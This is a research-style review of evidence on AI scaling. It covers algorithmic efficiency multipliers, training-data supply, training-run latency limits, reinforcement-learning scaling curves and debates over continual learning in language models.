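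MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports a study of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, in which scale alone explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. One would expect this result if most algorithmic progress came from a few scale-dependent algorithms, because their growing benefit would be counted as a benefit of scale. One would also expect it if algorithms mattered little, so the study does little to distinguish the two explanations.

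### Whether small experiments can find large gains

Researchers had earlier disagreed about how such algorithms are discovered. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) divided past improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team tested several on a 165-million-parameter network. Three that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, whereas published estimates for the Transformer at large scale were 10- to 50-fold. Josephson concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

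Critics replied that the history shows the opposite. The original experiments behind the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention (a way of saving memory when a model runs) used around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest runs of 2025. Josephson's team tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, and measured its effect on training, although it is meant to make models more efficient to run.

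Tom Davidson also argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson replied that what counts as a small experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of the best chips, which is enough to reveal an advantage that would not show up on a few.

The critics are right that researchers found the Transformer in small experiments, but this doesn't justify using a single multiplier. A method can look good at 10^19 FLOP and still give a gain ten times larger at 10^25. Forecasters would benefit from evidence that the gain grows predictably, so that G(C) could replace S. Researchers could get that evidence by training both the old and the new recipe at many scales, but they rarely do this once the new one has proved better.

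### Mixture-of-experts and data filtering

Later research suggests that Gundlach and colleagues were wrong to treat mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain over dense models at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The gain grows with compute in both papers, but their estimates of its size are inconsistent, since the larger one is for the smaller scale. Replacing the factor of two with seven would raise the revised total for 2012–2023 from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, again assuming that the gains multiply.

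A comment on the team's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explains why many comparisons underestimate the benefit of using only part of a network on each token. Using 1/8 of the network is worth about three times the compute, and using 1/32 is worth about six times. But to get these gains, a developer has to train on three or six times as much text per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model needs. Researchers who give both designs the same amount miss part of the benefit. The need for more text also limits how far the gain can grow, because developers will eventually run out of text.

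The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink with scale. Forethought describes a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A large network can probably learn from the good text without being harmed much by the bad, and filtering leaves less text to train on. If so, a forecaster who measured the gain from filtering on small models and applied it to the largest ones would overestimate progress.

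### How fast software improves

Estimates of how fast software progresses each year vary widely. Epoch AI collected several, including one from 2025 by the researcher Aaron Scher. Each number in the table is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls in a year.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 |
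| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2–50 |
| The same, comparing models directly | 10 | 2–400 |
| The same, simple regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 | 2–200 |

The writer of the Epoch AI post guesses about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

One reason for the spread is a shortage of data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top of a benchmark, so some trend lines rest on a handful of models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves about 240-million-fold a year.

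Estimates based on many models avoid such absurdities but need stronger assumptions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this could bias the result badly in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. These estimates also tend to assume that gains don't depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of an imaginary field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger Transformers. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that period, even though nobody improved them after the switch.

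Some progress may also be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity that it can use falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record the recovery as a 1.5-fold software gain. But a forecaster who estimates compute from the number of chips, and assumes that 60% of their capacity is always used, has already included that gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that such double-counting partly explains a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. If that rate had held for seven years, the total gain would be about 16,000-fold.

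### Better data counted as better algorithms

If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could account for this, since both models are Transformers with much the same structure. Developers have changed their training data much more, from lightly filtered web pages to text that they select, rewrite or generate for the skills they want. Most estimates compare finished models, so they can't separate the gains from better data from the gains from better algorithms.

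*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that separated the effects of data and model recipes. The experiment trained small models on different combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. It compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their losses, because a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data was worth 12 times the compute, and the newest model recipe was worth 3.7 times.

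Multiplying these gains also overstates their combined effect. Their product is about 44, but changing both the recipe and the data improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The researchers describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the threefold gap between 44 and 15 matters more than that fit to a forecaster who needs a compute multiplier.

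The result also depends on scale. The researchers point out that small networks can learn only a limited amount, so good data may help them more than it helps large ones. Better model recipes may be valuable mainly because they keep training stable in much larger networks, which an experiment with small networks can't measure. The Pile, a large and varied collection, did worse than the much smaller one from 2019, but the researchers expect it to do better at larger scales because the 2019 collection has only about 9 billion tokens.

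*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the rate of progress from training costs. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, more efficient code 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP needed, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the 1.57-fold a year in the experiment and well below most estimates for the largest models.

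Progress from data may be harder to extend than progress from algorithms. Most of the text collections in the experiment come from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive only so far. The experiment didn't test whether synthetic text can replace new human writing at the same quality, which remains an open question.

### How far a measured multiplier carries

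The evidence suggests that Transformers with ordinary modifications have parallel scaling curves. The modern and Retro versions improved with scale at nearly the same rate, and so did the Llama and Qwen models that Whitfill and colleagues compared over four OOMs. A multiplier for these modifications can probably be used a few OOMs away from where researchers measured it, but a multiplier for a change as large as the one from the LSTM to the Transformer can't.

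In the example where the gain over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.34. The table gives estimates of how far off a fixed multiplier would be at that rate, and at the slower C^0.2 of the invented recipes A and B.

| Increase in compute since the measurement | Error if the gain grows as C^0.2 | Error if it grows as C^0.34 |
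|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 6.3-fold | 23-fold |
| 10^10-fold | 100-fold | 2,500-fold |

An error of 1.3- or 1.6-fold is smaller than the uncertainty in the yearly rate of software progress when a company is planning its next training run, but in a forecast that reaches ten OOMs beyond today's runs, the multiplier could be wrong by two or three OOMs even if every measurement behind it is accurate. The old recipe might still reach the target with a finite amount of compute, as the scaling assumption requires, but nobody could estimate that amount, even roughly, from a multiplier measured today.

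## Evidence from scaling pre-training and reinforcement learning

A software multiplier compares two training recipes, but forecasters also need to know how far they can extrapolate the scaling curve of a single recipe. They have better evidence on this, because developers train small models before every large one and can check their predictions afterwards. Most of that evidence concerns pre-training. Researchers began publishing large scaling studies of reinforcement learning in language models only in 2025.

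### Predicting scores from pre-training compute

In 2020, Kaplan's team published power laws for loss, which the Chinchilla team corrected in 2022. These laws gave developers reason to think they could predict the results of a large training run from smaller ones. OpenAI tested this on GPT-4 by fitting a power law to runs with a thousandth of the compute and using it to predict GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The average improved smoothly with scale, but larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

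Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, recount that forecast and extend the idea to twelve benchmarks. Researchers often predict scores in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. The team, based at Apple, argues that the errors of the two stages compound, so it predicts the score directly. It ran 130 training experiments, with networks of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. For runs with 20 tokens per parameter, it fitted

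−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 50% and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.63, which raises the score to 65%, and a hundred times the compute raises it to 76%.

The team fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The error averaged 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend once, did slightly worse on average.

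These are good predictions, but even the largest runs used only about a five-hundredth of GPT-4's compute. The formula also can't predict when an ability first appears, because the team left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues assume that a model with unlimited compute could answer everything correctly, though they offer a variant for benchmarks with faulty questions. Because they assume this 100% ceiling, a close fit is no evidence that the training recipe would reach it.

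Developers post-train models before releasing them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what score a given amount of pre-training compute makes attainable after post-training. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the models at every level of compute. Then they checked whether models from the next few months stayed below it.

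On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a two-point gap matters, because if only 96% of models are below the curve, twice as many as expected are above it. A flat line that didn't depend on compute was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. On hard maths problems, the score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute kept rising, probably because post-training improved.

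Base models were already close to the attainable score on a test of broad knowledge, but far below it on maths and following instructions. A unit based on pre-training compute should therefore work better for knowledge than for maths, where much depends on the post-training a forecaster assumes for the reference recipe. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves on newer models, but only within the range of compute they had already fitted.

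### The stock of text

If a developer trains on r tokens per active parameter, the formula C = 6ND gives the number of tokens a run needs:

D = √(rC/6).

Under the Chinchilla rule, dense networks need about 20 tokens per parameter. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* points out that large modern models may need many more. Meta measured about 40 for a dense model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a mixture-of-experts network that uses 1/32 of its parameters on each token needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. Together these suggest about 240 tokens per active parameter.

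| Training run (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 240 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before any filtering. Spending more money doesn't increase the amount of existing human writing. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. Allowing for quality, repetition, images, audio and video, it expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by then, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in data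 becomes a 3,000-fold range in compute.

Sparse networks don't help much when the stock of text is fixed. They use six times as much text per active parameter, so the same stock is enough for a run only one-sixth as large, which roughly cancels their sixfold gain in efficiency.

Nesov cites experiments in which training on the same text five times worked almost as well as training on five times as much new text, and up to fifteen passes were still somewhat useful. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens would supply half the tokens that a sparse run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP needs. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about fourteen passes through 100 trillion tokens, which Nesov doubts would work well.

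Developers can also make or buy data. Epoch AI thinks AI-generated text could enlarge the supply substantially. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* rejects the comparison of data to fossil fuel, arguing that enough demand brings new supply, as it has in the market for training tasks. But expert-written tasks replace only some of what web text provides.

The supply of text still does not limit training at moderate scale. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose main pre-training phase used 30 trillion tokens of human text and no AI-generated text. That phase took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated with C = 6ND, or roughly 30,000 times less than the largest run in the table.

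Even if developers find enough text, a model may learn little from it. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, one participant replied that the world contains a huge number of rare things, so a model that has mastered everything that comes up once in a hundred billion tokens can still learn what comes up once in a trillion. This explains why returns diminish without stopping, but only if the new text resembles the old. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, gives the example of a model that trains on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling, but it wouldn't become more useful.

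### The time a training run takes

The steps of a training run have to happen in order, because each step processes a batch of text using the parameters from the previous step. Within each step, signals pass through the layers one after another and travel between chips, and adding chips can't make a step shorter than these delays. More chips do let a developer process larger batches, which reduces the number of steps, but beyond a critical batch size each further increase helps less.

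Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall and estimates that, with modern chips and networks, it would cap training runs at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers gives a similar result. If each batch has 60 million tokens, each step takes at least 0.3 seconds, and the run lasts nine months (the longest that Epoch AI assumes), the developer can run at most about 78 million steps, or 4.7 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 0.3 × D², where D is the number of tokens, so the run would use about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

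The cap grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the batch size or halving the time per step would raise it fourfold. Epoch AI suggests three ways to raise it further: connecting the chips differently, cutting communication delays, and increasing batch sizes more aggressively than is feasible now. Buying more of the same kind of chips would not be enough.

The cap is above any run that Epoch AI considers likely by 2030, so it matters little for forecasts of training runs this decade, but it matters more for what effective compute means. With a fixed batch size and step time, a run of 10^35 FLOP takes about 32 times as long as one of 10^32. If the smaller run just fits into nine months, the larger one takes 24 years. A forecaster can ignore this because effective compute counts only operations, but the forecast then refers to a run that nobody could finish in time to check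 it.

### Why a model has to succeed before it can learn from reward

In pre-training, a model can learn something from every token, however bad its predictions are. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works differently. A common method called GRPO gives each attempt a reward R, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the rewards of a whole group of attempts at the same problem:

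advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and no attempt is reinforced.

The chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

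| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.13% |

A model would need about 100,000 attempts for each success on a problem from the last row. In practice, developers skip such problems. Microsoft AI, for example, first makes 16 attempts at each problem and drops it unless between 5% and 80% of them succeed. It then brings the total to 128 attempts and keeps only problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%.

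Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much information a model gets from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. Each token of text provides up to 16 bits early in pre-training and a few bits later. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and only about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. The comparison overstates the relative value of pre-training, since most of the information in a web page concerns its wording rather than how to solve problems.

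The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on the model it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Pre-training loss predicted the final success rate with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths.

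AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess and similar games without human examples. It played against itself, an equally matched opponent, so it always had some wins to learn from. A language model facing a hard research problem has no such opponent, so it depends on developers to supply problems it can already solve sometimes.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

Toby Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025) uses charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. One shows o1's score on AIME, a maths contest, rising from about 20% to 80% when the model uses 100 times as much compute to think before answering. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so it would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to go from 20% to 80%. A later chart that includes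 o3 supports this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord estimates that, in general, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of extra compute to achieve the same gain as inference scaling, which uses more compute per answer. Developers could accept such poor returns because they started by spending so little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. A chart from xAI suggested that the two stages already cost the same for Grok 4 in July 2025. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

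Ord then compares this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Other estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, which by Ord's rule would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match. No developer could pay for that, so Ord expects most further gains from reasoning models to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

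The evidence for the factor of two is weak because it comes mainly from one company's charts and one maths contest, and because o1 and o3 were probably built on different base models. The figure of a million is weaker still because it comes from multiplying several rough conversion rates. In the *GATE* example, 100 times as much inference is equivalent to only ten times as much training. At that rate, a GPT-sized step would take 100 million times as much reinforcement learning.

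Another possible explanation for the shallow slope is that reasoning models write longer attempts as training goes on, which has little to do with how well they learn from rewards. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number. A developer with 100 times the compute then gets only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart. Developers can control length, so if this explanation is right, the slope is specific to OpenAI's recipe and others may do better. A lack of information per attempt would explain the slope less easily. If every attempt were a thousand times less informative than the same amount of text, the curve would move three orders of magnitude to the right but could keep its shape.

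The most important objection is that no sensible developer would scale up reinforcement learning a millionfold without scaling up pre-training too. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a network of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. If something similar holds for large language models, developers should scale up both stages together, and more pre-training would also make each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute more productive. Ord considers this less promising because larger pre-training runs had begun to give disappointing results. GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute but seemed to Ord a smaller advance than earlier steps. Critics replied that it scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a software engineering test, and that OpenAI hadn't given it the reasoning training that newer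 models received.

### Curves with a ceiling

Shortly before Ord's analysis appeared, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the first large study of how reinforcement learning scales in language models. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted success rates on maths problems with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

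where R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. They chose this curve instead of a power law because it gave more stable fits.

The ScaleRL recipe combines existing techniques. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Both tests used held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, although scores on AIME also rose.

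Training recipes differed in their performance ceilings as well as their speed. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so the option that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

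For ScaleRL, B was about 2. At that steepness, a model gets 90% of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute, whereas Ord estimated 10,000 times for the same range of scores on AIME. These are different measures, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. A likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, while a company raises the ceiling during training. Microsoft AI disclosed that during its main maths and science run, it increased the maximum length of an attempt from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 and switched to newer base models. Scores kept rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps. The long, shallow line in OpenAI's charts may likewise consist of several short, steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last.

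Reinforcement learning can't scale far on compute alone. A forecaster who assumes 1,000 times more compute for this stage also has to assume that developers will supply a larger base model, longer attempts and new problems. These changes all adapt the same training method, but they take work.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also shows log-linear gains on the training problems and smooth gains on tasks outside the training set. Its chart plots progress against training steps, so it doesn't show how much compute each gain took.

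A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the S-curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to two training runs that used the same 14-billion-parameter base model, and both matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. The runs then continued to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The run trained only on maths problems stayed close to the straight line, but the one that also included coding problems levelled off. Nothing in the first 200 steps had indicated this difference. Predictions were good for maths and less reliable for coding and planning.

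*Predictable GRPO* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect saturation, deriving it from a simplified model of how training proceeds. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, both kinds of curve are good approximations over a limited range of compute, so a close fit within that range is weak evidence that either curve holds beyond it.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions across a wider range, but in the computer game Craftax rather than with a language model. The fitted laws were accurate at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them. But the best achievable performance didn't follow one straight line throughout training, and according to the paper, some environments may have no scaling law at all.

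| Work | What the curve predicts | Compute in the test, relative to the largest run in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 | Programming score after pre-training | 1,000 times |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve benchmark scores after pre-training | Up to 6.7 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attainable scores after post-training | Same range, newer models |
| Khatri and colleagues | Maths success rate during reinforcement learning | 2 to 2.8 times |
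| Cheng and colleagues | Maths, coding and planning scores during reinforcement learning | Nearly 2 times |
| *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Performance in a computer game | 10 to 100 times |

Forecasts that reach four to ten OOMs beyond today's runs go further than any of these tests. For pre-training, they go at least one OOM further. For reinforcement learning in language models, the published tests cover less than half an OOM, and one of the two runs in the latest study had already deviated from the straight-line trend.

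### Nesov's slowdown argument

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov combined a financial forecast with doubts about reinforcement learning. The compute of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, largely because companies were spending more on each system. Nesov estimated that a system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and thought spending $770 billion would be impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The compute of the largest systems would then grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but take until about 2050 to grow 2,000-fold again.

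One participant in the discussion thought growth would slow less, to about 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep producing more chips and suppliers' profit margins would shrink. At that rate, 2,000-fold growth takes 17 years instead of 22. Nesov answered that lower margins would save less than three years. Another participant expected any slowdown in AI progress to come two or three years after the slowdown in compute growth, because developers need time to learn to use the systems they have.

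If money ran short, forecasts based on compute growing at the old rate would be too early. The scaling assumption could still be true, because today's training methods might still work at a scale nobody can afford. Spending hasn't stalled so far. Anthropic's spending on computation was growing about fourfold a year in 2026, but Nesov's deadline hasn't arrived yet.

Nesov's doubts about reinforcement learning bear on the assumption more directly. In 2025 there was no public evidence that it kept working beyond a modest amount of training, or that the results carried over far beyond competition maths and coding. It might mostly bring out abilities the base model already had, in which case the base model would limit how much training could achieve. One group got similar results by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 worked examples. Another compared models before and after reinforcement learning by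 pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only the first.

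Later evidence has largely answered the doubt about scale. Khatri and colleagues trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, Microsoft AI trained for thousands of steps, and both saw continued gains. Microsoft AI started from a base model that had not been trained on worked-out reasoning traces, so the model was not copying another AI's reasoning. After training, the model reached 97% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering.

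It is less clear whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on maths alone, and its pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. For this task at least, that contradicts Nesov's suggestion that the base model's score at the crossing point might be an upper bound. But pass@1,024 fell on several maths tests. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't occur in 16 answers from the base model, though some of those strategies would probably have appeared in a larger sample. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, training on hard puzzles brought out correct moves to which the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

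Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@k, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model has learned a new strategy. Whether the strategy is new may not matter much to a forecaster. If a model goes from using the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts to using it half the time, it can do something that nobody could have relied on it to do before. The limit in the table of success rates does matter, because training can't directly reinforce a strategy so rare that it never produces a success. Training on related, easier problems may make such a strategy more common first.

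Nesov's doubt about generalisation has held up best. When Cheng and colleagues trained two base models on the same maths problems, both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved coding but not everything else. Meta reports steady gains on tasks outside its training set, but doesn't say how different those tasks were from the ones it trained on. Microsoft AI trained separate models for science and maths, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one. It would have had less reason to do this if maths training reliably improved everything else. If transfer stays this uneven, developers can still extend the recipe to new skills, but will have to build training tasks for many of them.

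## Arguments that the current recipe lacks an essential ability

Developers can build practice tasks only for skills they think of in advance. People learn much of a new job by doing it, and several prominent researchers think today's training recipe leaves out whatever makes this possible. If they are right, the recipe could level off below the capabilities in the forecasts even if every scaling curve researchers have fitted is accurate.

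Critics point to different gaps. Models stop learning when training ends, they need far more examples than people do, and some critics think they use the wrong kind of learning algorithm. Solving one of these problems wouldn't necessarily solve the others. For example, a system that kept learning for years might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

### Learning on the job

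*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models lack it, so a user who explains something in one conversation usually has to explain it again in the next. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and didn't expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed several months later.

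Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, gives a detailed argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026). His example of continual learning is a system such as AlphaZero, which updated its own parameters after each round of games and kept improving. The table pairs each step of his argument with a reply.

| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| Real continual learning builds new concepts on top of earlier ones, which requires changing the parameters. | Notes, databases and long contexts may do enough of the same work. |
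| A released model's parameters stay fixed. | Developers can update them regularly. |
| A fixed network can't reproduce what a learning algorithm does over millions of steps. | A model can write down what it works out and build on it later. |
| Training a model to imitate people therefore can't teach it to learn as they do. | Developers can write a separate learning procedure instead. |

To defend the first step, Byrnes imagines giving someone from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking them for a cheaper laser scanner. The person could look up any fact about pulsed lasers but would need years of study to understand the answers. A commenter objected that textbooks contain connected explanations as well as facts. Byrnes replied that a reader still has to learn from those explanations, which people do by changing their brains.

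The third step is the most contested. Byrnes proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its context, the text it can draw on while it works. He predicts the model couldn't solve tricky problems that go beyond the book. A Transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Byrnes claims that this chain of new concepts is too long for one pass, and that the model has to start over at every new token.

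One commenter replied that the tokens a model writes carry the results of its last layers back to its first. The model could write an explanation of matrices suited to how it processes text, then use it in every later pass. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing such explanations. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, so the model's notes only make the textbook longer. Another participant agreed with Byrnes, arguing that squeezing months of human learning into about ten successive steps of concept formation would be extremely inefficient.

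Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the indirect evidence is hard to interpret. Byrnes points out that models do worst in unusual private codebases and that developers spend billions of dollars on training data, which both fit his view that models understand mainly what they saw in training. But a critic observed that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Byrnes replied that a model may have read two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century of nonstop reading, so it can do such tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but this answer can explain almost any success after the fact. The experiment would be a fairer test because the researchers would decide beforehand what to leave out of the model's training data.

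Byrnes's argument is about a model that developers train once and then leave unchanged, and he says it doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence. He accepts that future models might reproduce what a group of human geniuses could work out in a minute, but not what the geniuses would invent if sealed in a data centre for 100 years. A developer who retrains the model every month is running a real learning algorithm, and Byrnes leaves open whether a good enough version exists. The practical questions are then how long a model can work between updates and how much it can learn from each one.

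### Memory files and frequent updates

Kokotajlo suggests that large file systems and regular updates might compensate for the lack of continual learning, but this depends on both kinds of memory improving. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects better notes and longer contexts to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any breakthrough. It also reports that when the context began with an irrelevant note, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning it, while Anthropic's Claude ignored it. A memory that holds years of work will contain many irrelevant notes, so models will have to become much better at ignoring them.

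Updating the parameters is harder. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes current models as having two superhuman memories, one in the parameters and one in the context, with no way to move information from the context into the parameters. It argues that research may soon provide one. One candidate is a technique from Sakana AI, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because storing a document is much easier than building a new field of knowledge.

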